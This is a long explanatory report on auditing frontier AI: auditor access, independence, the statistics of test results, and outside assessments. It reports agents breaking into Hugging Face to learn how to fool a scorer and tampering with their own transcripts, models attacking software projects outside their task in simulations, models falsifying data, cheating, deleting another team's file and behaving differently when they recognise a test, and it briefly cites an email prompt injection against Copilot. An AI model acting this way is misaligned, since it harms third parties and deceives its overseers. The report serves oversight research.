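How much additional access helps an auditor depends on the question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of a model's internals they could access, how many queries they could make, and how large they were.

In one task, the simulated auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people, and extra queries and computing helped more than access to the model's internals. In another, it had to detect whether a developer had reported the model's real response or swapped in its response to a different input, and access to the internals was decisive. In a third, it had to recognise lies by four large language models. Most of the benefit came from seeing the last internal layer before the output, and deeper access did not always help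 with kinds of lies the auditor had not trained on.

The first two tasks used over a thousand tiny classifiers each, so the results may not fully carry over to a frontier model. Still, they suggest that auditors should ask for the access they need to test a particular claim. An auditor without access to the internals may be able to compensate with more queries when measuring bias, but probably not when checking whether the developer has tampered with the evidence. Goyal and colleagues also cite an exercise in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not.

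### Protecting secrets during an audit

In May 2026, a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published the most detailed plan for making access secure. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on three workshops and discussions with 39 experts. Google supported the project, which covered only models with unpublished weights.

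The taskforce rated how much each type of access adds to risks such as theft, tampering and accidental leaks. It rated permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous and ordinary queries and evaluation results as among the least, though no type was free of risk. Stolen passwords and accounts left open after an audit made every other risk worse, so some of the most useful precautions are ordinary security measures. The ratings are expert judgments, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and there is little public evidence of leaks through auditors to test them against.

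Under their proposals, developers and evaluators would screen the people involved, and evaluators would have to pass a security check before getting access. Sensitive work would take place in controlled environments that block data export. Some of these would use secure enclaves, which are isolated parts of a computer that protect whatever is running inside. Each evaluator's access tier would depend on their clearance and the scope of the task, and access would expire automatically.

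The taskforce borrows three access levels from Charnock and colleagues for the tiers. Unlike assurance levels, these describe only how much access an evaluator has. The lowest covers queries and basic documents, the middle one adds fine-tuning and some internals, and the highest gives access to the whole model. But Charnock and colleagues put a model's full written reasoning in the lowest level, while the taskforce puts it in the middle one.

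Evaluators who found a dangerous capability would have to tell the developer within an agreed number of hours, and both sides would follow a disclosure procedure. This would give the developer time to fix the problem before criminals learn of it. The taskforce leaves much of the procedure to later work, and the hardest part is deciding what an evaluator may do if the developer ignores the warning. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues propose taking serious unresolved concerns to the company's board and eventually to a government body.

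Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that can read them can train its next model on them. The taskforce's proposal to log and review evaluators' sessions could expose those questions. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports a method that uses cryptographic guarantees to protect both the developer's trade secrets and the evaluator's questions. It describes its trial as the first successful evaluation of this kind on a frontier-class proprietary model. The next step is to extend the method to the largest models, which run across many machines at once.

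### Researchers nobody invited

Some useful testing happens without the developer's permission. In early 2025, independent researchers at Aim Security Labs found that an email containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot leak private data. A scheme that protects only auditors with contracts would not cover researchers like these.

Independent researchers who test chatbots are in an awkward legal position. To find out whether a chatbot gives dangerous help, they have to ask for that help, so the developer's software receives much the same messages that a criminal would send. The developer may close their accounts or accuse them of breaking its terms of use. Fear of this can deter people from testing or from reporting what they find.

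Hurel and colleagues list liability waivers and safe harbours for good-faith research among their proposed contract terms, but an uninvited researcher has no contract. Brundage and colleagues go further and propose that both policymakers and developers create targeted safe harbours for researchers who follow established best practices. They also want to avoid a liability gap. Someone who extracts instructions for a weapon and posts them online, for example, shouldn't escape responsibility by calling it research.

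A legal safe harbour would protect auditors better than a company's promise. A developer can agree not to sue auditors or close their accounts, but it can't bind a prosecutor or a customer whose data the test exposed. Lawmakers would also need to set the conditions carefully, because a student working alone might not qualify if they were copied from the procedures of professional audit firms.

### What a clean test result proves

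A model's true failure rate could be well above zero even if an auditor sees no failures in 3,000 test conversations.

If the model fails in a fraction *p* of conversations and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If no failures occur, the auditor finds the 95% upper bound on *p* by solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *np* is about 3 and the upper bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

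For 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't rule out a rate just under that. If people hold 10 million conversations a day with the product, the result is compatible with up to 10,000 failures a day.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows, at 10 million conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
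| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

Ten thousand failures a day might be tolerable if the model is giving wrong restaurant opening hours, but not if it is encouraging suicide.

The same calculation shows how hard it is to find a rare failure. If a model fails once in 100,000 conversations, an auditor needs about 300,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once. With 3,000 trials, the chance is about 3%.

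To run 300,000 conversations in a week, an auditor would need to run about 30 a minute, day and night. Software can do this with short questions, but 300,000 hour-long agent tasks would take about 34 years of running time, so the auditor would have to run many copies of the model at once. The answers also need marking. An automatic marker that wrongly flagged one good answer in 1,000 would raise about 300 false alarms, while the auditor would expect only three real failures among the 300,000 answers.

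### When the calculation breaks down

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Test questions often don't meet either condition. If an auditor writes 30 questions and rewords each one 100 times, the result is closer to 30 trials than to 3,000. Short questions in English are weak evidence of how a model behaves in long conversations in Tamil, and some harms, such as emotional dependence, may take weeks to develop. If an auditor finds a failure and the developer fixes it, the auditor can't count a clean rerun of the same questions as new evidence, because the developer may have fixed only the model's answers to those questions.

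An auditor could instead draw a random sample of real conversations. This solves much of the problem, but it is only possible after release and requires access to the logs, which raises privacy problems.

The calculation also assumes that failures occur by chance, but people who want to misuse a model look for them. Even an unskilled attacker whose independent attempts each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of working has a 95% chance of at least one success in 3,000 attempts. A skilled attacker learns from each refusal and can share a successful method with thousands of others. For misuse, a count of clean trials is therefore less informative than knowing who tried to break the safeguards, how long they spent and what access they had. Casper and colleagues note that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

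### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. If it behaves better, the auditor will underestimate its failure rate in deployment. Running more trials makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this bias.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could recognise tests. The researchers collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model which kind it was looking at. They scored the answers using AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

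Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted. The bound could be wrong if a model answered dishonestly, and they did not test for this. The real conversations they used also came from public collections, which may not resemble a developer's traffic.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined models' internal signals rather than asking the models questions. In all six models it studied, a simple classifier could use these signals to separate test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an opinion on a frontier model's alignment. The model remarked so often that it was being tested that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

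Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they remarked that they were being tested. This is reassuring, but it covers only cases where the model mentions the test. According to Krywko, researchers at the nonprofit Transluce found in August 2026 that models also adapt to whom they think they are talking to, for example answering more cautiously when they believe the person works at an AI company. The effects were small on average. Newer models no longer mentioned the person's identity in their reasoning, as older ones sometimes did, so the behaviour is harder to spot.

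Li and colleagues recommend publishing a test-recognition score next to every safety result, so that readers know how much to discount it. Auditors with access to a model's internals can run another check. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal signals so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, would rather sample a model's behaviour when nothing indicates that it is being tested. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling real use doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems.

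## How auditors are qualified, paid and kept independent

An auditor with full access may still soften its report if the company it audits can cut off its income. In most audit markets, the audited firm chooses the auditor, pays it and receives its report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a large field experiment on the effects of changing this arrangement.

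### How a company can influence its auditor

Auditors can lose their independence without anyone offering a bribe. If a developer gets quotes from three audit firms and one is known for being difficult, it can hire one of the others. All three firms then learn that a reputation for being difficult loses them work. An auditor who already has the contract faces the same pressure when it comes up for renewal. Price competition adds to the problem because skipping most of the testing is the cheapest way to produce a certificate.

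Desai, whose firm, Schellman, sells AI audits, warns that even a strict auditor can produce a favourable report if the audit's scope is narrow, and that customers may mistake that report for approval of the whole system.

A developer that chooses which audits to publish can mislead the public even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a model is so borderline that a competent auditor has an even chance of approving it. A developer that quietly commissions three independent reviews has a 7 in 8 chance of getting at least one approval, and it can publish that one and withhold the others.

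Credit ratings offer some evidence that payment affects judgement. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study in which an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than its more commercially minded ratings team did.

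### Conflicts particular to AI

Few people know how to test a frontier model, so developers may want the same specialists as both advisers and auditors. An evaluator who helped design a safeguard and later assesses it is judging their own work.

Evaluators can also depend on a developer that pays them nothing. METR, for example, has used free credits from OpenAI. Early access to an unreleased model may be worth more to a research group than a fee, because the group can't do its work without that access. The developer can influence evaluators without threatening them, because it can invite a different group next time.

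Losing a relationship with a developer matters less to an evaluator that has other sources of work and money. In a discussion of *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a commenter from the AI safety group Redwood Research wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer" but wouldn't threaten Redwood's existence. It would threaten the existence of an organisation that only tests unreleased models.

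Shared funders and staff are harder to deal with. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, for its members' ties to the industry through billionaires, their foundations and people changing jobs. The Forum has independence rules, AEF-1, but Bak-Coleman objects that their employment check doesn't cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. Donors can also have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In an invented example, a man leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and starts an evaluation organisation with money from a company investor's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary.

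Some people move from AI developers to auditing organizations. Miles Brundage, first author on the proposal for four assurance levels, led policy research at OpenAI before launching the auditing institute AVERI, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI then endorsed the Illinois bill that will require large developers to commission audits from 2028. Such a history is a reason to check someone's work, but it isn't evidence that any particular report is biased. Excluding everyone who has worked for a frontier developer would also exclude many of the people who know where to look. Banning auditors from holding shares in a developer, or from negotiating a job with it during an evaluation, would exclude far fewer of them.

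More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators working inside AI companies. Under its conditions, developers should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them or make any reward depend on their findings. The evaluators should have full editorial control. Each developer should also bring in several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements, which is a useful check because a lenient report is easier to spot beside a stricter one. But a developer could meet all three financial conditions and still drop an evaluator whose findings it disliked.

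### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to change auditors' incentives comes from factories in the western Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996, the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to hire outside auditors, who would measure their emissions and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed relevant science or engineering degrees and recertification by the Board every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The Board could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

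In practice, a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. That was less than the measurements cost, so some auditors presumably didn't take them. The Board considered the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the Board to test a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put about half of the plants into the new system for two years and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

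- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These back-checkers could not compete for the same audits.
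- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy.

To measure accuracy, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading for each pollutant from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the back-check readings, so a perfect match scored zero. They averaged these scores separately for water and air pollutants, then took the mean of the two averages. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. This kept the average at 45,000, so the scheme cost no more than in its first year.

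Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. On average, auditors understated pollution by 0.30 standard deviations. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, and raised reported readings by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations.

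About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest ones had improved. The Board reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an honest report.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 in the second year. The improvement held when the researchers compared the same firms across the two systems, so it came from firms reporting differently when their incentives changed, not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

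The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that each change depended on the others. With higher pay alone, auditors could keep the extra money and still take bribes. With back-checks but no random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still win business. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of a proper audit. The researchers have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments themselves helped.

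### What carries over to language models

AI audit firms that depend on repeat business have much the same incentives as Gujarat's auditors did, and the Illinois law still has developers commission their own auditors. Gujarat's auditors had certificates and professional rules, which suggests that these safeguards can't be relied on to overcome those incentives.

The comparison with pollution audits fails on measurement. Two competent teams sampling the same wastewater with the same equipment should get similar readings, and the law sets the pollution limit. When teams test whether a model will help with a biological weapon, they may disagree even if both are competent, because one is better at getting past the model's filters. If their pay depended on matching each other's results, the better team could lose money for finding more, and both would have a reason to run the same familiar tests.

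Back-checks make more sense for factual findings, such as whether a filter was on or whether a reported score matches the test logs. They need not be extensive. If an auditor misreports ten results and a second team independently rechecks each result with 20% probability, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

Random assignment is also harder with so few auditors. The experiment had 42 audit firms to draw on in its first year and 34 in its second. A regulator choosing an auditor for a frontier developer might have only one or two left after excluding those with a conflict of interest or without the right expertise.

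Honest auditors can be fooled when they inspect factories or test language models, and changing how they are paid doesn't solve this. Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls that day. Similarly, a model may behave better when it detects a test.

The cleaner air and water also depended on a regulator that punished bad results. Miranda Bogen leads AI governance work at the Center for Democracy and Technology and previously led responsible AI strategy at Meta. Bogen thinks outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). The Gujarat results support this view, because the plants would have had much less reason to clean up if the Board had ignored truthful reports.

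### Company audits after Enron

The United States chose a different remedy after Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also sold the company consulting services, so challenging Enron's accounts could have put that income at risk. In 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted the other services that auditors could sell to companies they audited.

The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private nonprofit overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. The board decides who may audit listed companies, inspects and investigates audit firms, and can fine them. Before this, the accounting profession had largely regulated itself.

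Companies still choose and pay their auditors, although the Act moved the decision from executives to a committee of the board. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change audit firms periodically, but Congress required only that the partners in charge of an audit rotate. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

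An oversight board for AI auditors could compare the work of several firms, which no single developer or customer can do. It could notice that one auditor never finds anything wrong, for example, and ask to see its working papers. But inspectors need some agreement about what a competent audit looks like. The accounting board can use detailed standards, and an AI board would have far less guidance to check against.

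### Comparing the remedies

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign one to each job and pay them from fees collected from developers. This resembles the Gujarat system without its back-checks and accuracy payments. The main weakness is that developers would choose whether to pay the fees, so a company with something to hide could stay out unless customers or the law gave it a strong reason to join.

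The Federation also worries that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more exposed to partisan influence. This exposure is a reason to have private auditors do the technical work, but it is also a risk for the proposal, because the government would oversee the body that assigns the auditors.

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it costs or leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on financial interests | Auditors no longer gain from the developer's success through shares, consulting work or fees tied to a good result | Shrinks a small pool of experts; doesn't cover friendships or hopes of a future job |
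| Payment from a levy | The developer can't withhold the fee or bargain over it | Somebody has to set the fee, and auditors will cut corners if it is too low |
| Assignment by a regulator | The developer can't shop for a lenient auditor | Needs enough qualified auditors; the regulator may choose badly or under political pressure |
| Rotation | Limits cosy relationships and lets a successor find old mistakes | Each new auditor has to learn the company's systems, and still wants to please the next client |
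| Re-inspection | Catches false and careless reports | Pays for some work twice and shows secrets to more people; works poorly where methods differ |
| Disclosure | Lets readers discount a report from a conflicted auditor | Leaves the conflict in place, and readers may not know how much to discount |
| Liability of auditors | Makes negligent work expensive for the auditor | Raises insurance costs, encourages vague conclusions and may drive out small firms |

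Rotation looks weak on this evidence, because Gujarat already had a three-year limit when auditors were filing false reports. Disclosure imposes little burden, so it could be required immediately, but it shouldn't replace the other remedies. Bans on shareholding and contingent fees, and spot checks of factual findings, are also easy to justify now. Assignment by a regulator would probably do more than any of these to stop developers shopping for auditors, but it will work properly only once there are more auditors.

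Liability is the hardest to judge. An auditor who might have to compensate victims has a good reason to be careful. But the losses from a serious AI accident could far exceed the assets of a small nonprofit, which might then close or refuse the work. A cap on damages would help such groups survive but weaken the incentive to be careful.

### Skills and accreditation

Auditing a frontier developer takes two kinds of skill that few people combine. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how attackers might exploit them, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine governance, internal controls and evidence. A skilled technical evaluator might break a filter without asking whether customers are using the same version of the model. An accountant would think to ask, but might not be able to tell whether a failed attack on the filter was a serious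 attempt.

A mixed team is the obvious answer. Desai points to a joint offering from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and AIUC, which runs a certification for AI agents called AIUC-1. The offering pairs the accountants' established SOC 2 examination of a company's controls with technical tests that AIUC repeats every quarter. This is promising, although testing an agent is a smaller job than auditing the company that trained the underlying model.

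An outside body would typically accredit an auditor after examining its staff, methods and handling of conflicts of interest. It would then re-examine the auditor periodically and withdraw accreditation if the auditor no longer met the required standards. The international standard ISO/IEC 42006 already sets requirements for bodies that certify how organisations manage AI.

The AI auditing profession that accreditation would recognise is still forming. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and examines the case for making it a profession. Assurance methods have made some progress. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tested an assurance framework on systems that included a public agency's tool for allocating resources, and interviewed six experts about the framework. They found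 early evidence that different organisations could use it and that it could identify problems specific to each system. These results are encouraging, but a resource allocation tool has a much narrower purpose than a frontier model.

Accreditation can also come too early. If the first rules favor the methods existing firms already use, a newcomer with better tests may struggle to qualify. Desai warns that smaller developers might be unable to afford the assessments.

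### The risk of empty approvals

A law can create demand for auditors much faster than universities and employers can train them. If developers must have a certificate by a certain date, firms will sell them one whether or not the tests are good. A certificate based on poor tests could be worse than none, because customers may take fewer precautions and the developer can cite it after an accident.

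The Center for Democracy and Technology points out that valid tests are difficult to design, that assessors can't easily predict how people will use or misuse a system, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. Besides setting conditions for the choice of auditor, the center wants assessment schemes to cover the most consequential sources of risk and the harms that affect people most. Broadband Breakfast, summarising the center's work, notes that industry proposals mostly concentrate on catastrophic risks and may overlook civil rights and liberties. The center also warns of capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the industry, and of "regulatory moats", meaning rules that protect established companies from new competitors.

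Governments could help create the missing auditors. The European think tank interface recommends that the EU and its member states fund competitions and grants to build the market, and consider expanding their own evaluation bodies along the lines of Britain's AI Security Institute. Government evaluators could do some of the work while private firms train staff, and later check those firms' reports. The Federation of American Scientists similarly argues for steady funding, which would let new firms enter the market without relying on one large client.

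This addresses the shortage of people well but only partly addresses weak methods. interface cites an estimate that AI assurance will be worth $276 billion a year by 2030, but a market of that size could still consist largely of poor audits. Gujarat's auditors had reliable ways to measure pollution and needed a reason to use them, whereas nobody can yet measure some of the most serious AI risks as reliably.

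Until someone does, lawmakers can reduce the danger by letting auditors certify only facts, such as whether a developer ran the tests it promised, and making them label broader judgements about risk as opinions.

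## What outside assessments have found so far

By December 2026, outsiders had investigated a serious incident at a frontier developer, tested dozens of models and ranked them by how often they cheat. Most of this work does not qualify as an audit, because the assessors ran tests or answered agreed questions without judging the developer's claims against criteria set in advance. The work still shows what outsiders can find with the access they get.

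### Who does the assessing

METR comes closest to auditing, because it reviews Anthropic's risk reports and judges specific claims the company makes. It takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though it accepts free use of their models. But METR works by invitation, agrees on the questions with the developer, and lets the developer remove confidential material before publication.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the British government's science and technology department, tests models before release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, does similar work. Developers cooperate with both voluntarily, and both run evaluations rather than audits. UK AISI often tests models with their safeguards off. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers attacks on a realistic company network tested this way, so the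 results don't apply to the public products.

Apollo Research, which looks mainly for deceptive behaviour, found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs of a simulated research task, according to *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical commentary on OpenAI's September 2026 release of the model. MindStudio reports that Apollo had about three days for its tests. That is probably too little time to find out why a model falsifies data about once in 600 runs.

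Commercial testers sell similar work. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports large gains on hacking challenges at every level except the hardest, where the model solved none. These results measure a danger but don't show whether OpenAI's safeguards contain it. Irregular also thanks OpenAI for the depth of testing it allowed, which suggests that Irregular's access depended on OpenAI's permission and was not a right.

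### The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in

The fullest outside inquiry so far followed a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. The break-in has since led to lawsuits. METR published the results in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, joined them on contract.

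Their mandate was to answer seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, the order of events, how the agents reasoned, whether they concealed their actions and how they collaborated. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test's design had contributed to the behaviour.

OpenAI also chose the dates, June 26 to July 13. That period left out the unauthorised message boards that agents had been using in training since May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's systems. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. The inquiry could therefore establish what the agents did and, to some extent, why, but not whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

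METR had previously said that a full investigation could take weeks or months and would trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It also saw a place for narrower inquiries that establish the basic facts sooner, and the six-day on-site inquiry it then carried out fits that description.

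#### The records

OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their raw reasoning. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

On their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set. OpenAI selected these with a simpler rule meant to catch every agent that had used the board.

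The investigators then tested whether the records were complete by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although many transcripts had small gaps. Any auditor could use the same check, because it doesn't rely on the developer's word.

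#### What the agents did, and why

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them quickly joined in.

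The test asked each agent to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software. Its designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be exploited in the required way, so many agents had an impossible task. These agents looked for a general method of fooling the automatic scorer. That search led to the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues judged that the main motive was to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers.

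In their reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined anyway, because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Some took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own task. Much of this effort was unnecessary, because the agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts for signs of cheating and, as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check.

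An investigator with only network logs could have counted the attackers but would probably have assumed they were after the answers. This is a strong argument for giving investigators the models' full reasoning.

In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The official report could not draw such a broad conclusion because its scope excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

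#### What the investigators could not check

OpenAI had deactivated the main model after the incident, so the investigators couldn't rerun it to test their explanations. They could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves.

The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. About 7% of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent did. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious trial, but they could not rule out subtler tampering. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained wide access to its systems, so the agents might have altered that record too, though the investigators thought this unlikely.

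The largest weakness was that the investigators had to delegate most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and their mistakes sometimes went unnoticed for a while. They left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, which made some deceptive behaviour sound innocent.

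Sol was one of the two models that took part in the attack. The investigators didn't catch it lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. Having a different company's model reread a sample of the transcripts would have been a useful check, if OpenAI had been willing to let that model see them.

#### The $400,000 in credits

The investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided for free. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) presents this as a difficulty for independent verification because OpenAI was the company under investigation.

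METR disclosed the free credits from OpenAI and spent them on the inquiry, so they were not much of a bribe, but they did make the inquiry dependent on OpenAI. OpenAI first let the investigators process 40 million tokens a minute and later raised the limit to 400 million. If it had refused to raise the limit, they would have covered far less of the evidence, and nobody could have accused OpenAI of hiding anything. Payment from a common fund would remove the dependence on free credits, though an investigator would still need the developer's permission to run confidential transcripts through any model.

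### Tests by the UK institute

In the same month, agents that the UK institute was testing also took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, UK AISI disclosed. The actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking challenge with live internet access. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safety classifiers off, took two. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. A second outside tester announced similar findings on the same day in August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

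OpenAI learned of its model's actions from the institute, so an outsider found something the developer had missed. But the institute's test had put the public at risk. OpenAI notes that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack but didn't explain how they could use the open internet.

The institute tested GPT-6 Astra before release entirely in simulation. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, it gave the model difficult hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be available by chance. Other language models generated the results of each action, so nothing reached a real network.

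GPT-6 Astra attacked software projects outside its task in 29.2% of UK AISI's simulations, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026). UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did.

OpenAI had reached the opposite ranking. It drew on the Hugging Face incident to build a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accordingly describes Astra as better aligned than Sol.

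Both results can be correct, because the two tests put the models in different situations. A developer that designs a test around a known failure may miss the next variation on it. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. A buyer who read only the 0% result on launch day would have formed a much too favourable impression.

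The institute chose situations that would encourage attacks and turned off the classifiers that might have blocked them, so the 29.2% figure does not estimate how often Astra attacks anyone in ordinary use. Small changes in the set-up also greatly affect the results. MindStudio reports unauthorised actions in 60 of 499 simulated runs in one configuration and 2 of 500 in a later one, and calls this an improvement. But the critical commentary on Astra's release links a rate of 12%, which matches 60 in 499, to runs where it was unclear whether internet use was allowed. If these are the same runs, part of the improvement may have come from clearer instructions rather than a better-behaved model.

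UK AISI also found that models didn't consistently admit to cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time, so future investigators can't rely on asking them. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that several of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. OpenAI reported the same about Astra, which is less likely than Sol to write incriminating information into its reasoning. The Hugging Face investigators relied on that kind of reasoning to establish the agents' motives.

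### Comparing models from different companies

The UK institute's simulations covered only OpenAI's models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests many developers' models on the same tasks. In December 2026 it launched a public tracker with 17 sets of tests, one of which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary work.

That test puts each model through 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Cheating ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, so a company's name is a poor guide to how a particular model will behave.

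The tracker also measures safeguards against misuse. Its chemical and biological tests use known methods of getting around a model's refusals and record the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives these results for three models from November:

| Model | Chemical weapons safeguards broken, per attempt | Biological weapons safeguards broken, per attempt | Runs with cheating |
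| --- | --- | --- | --- |
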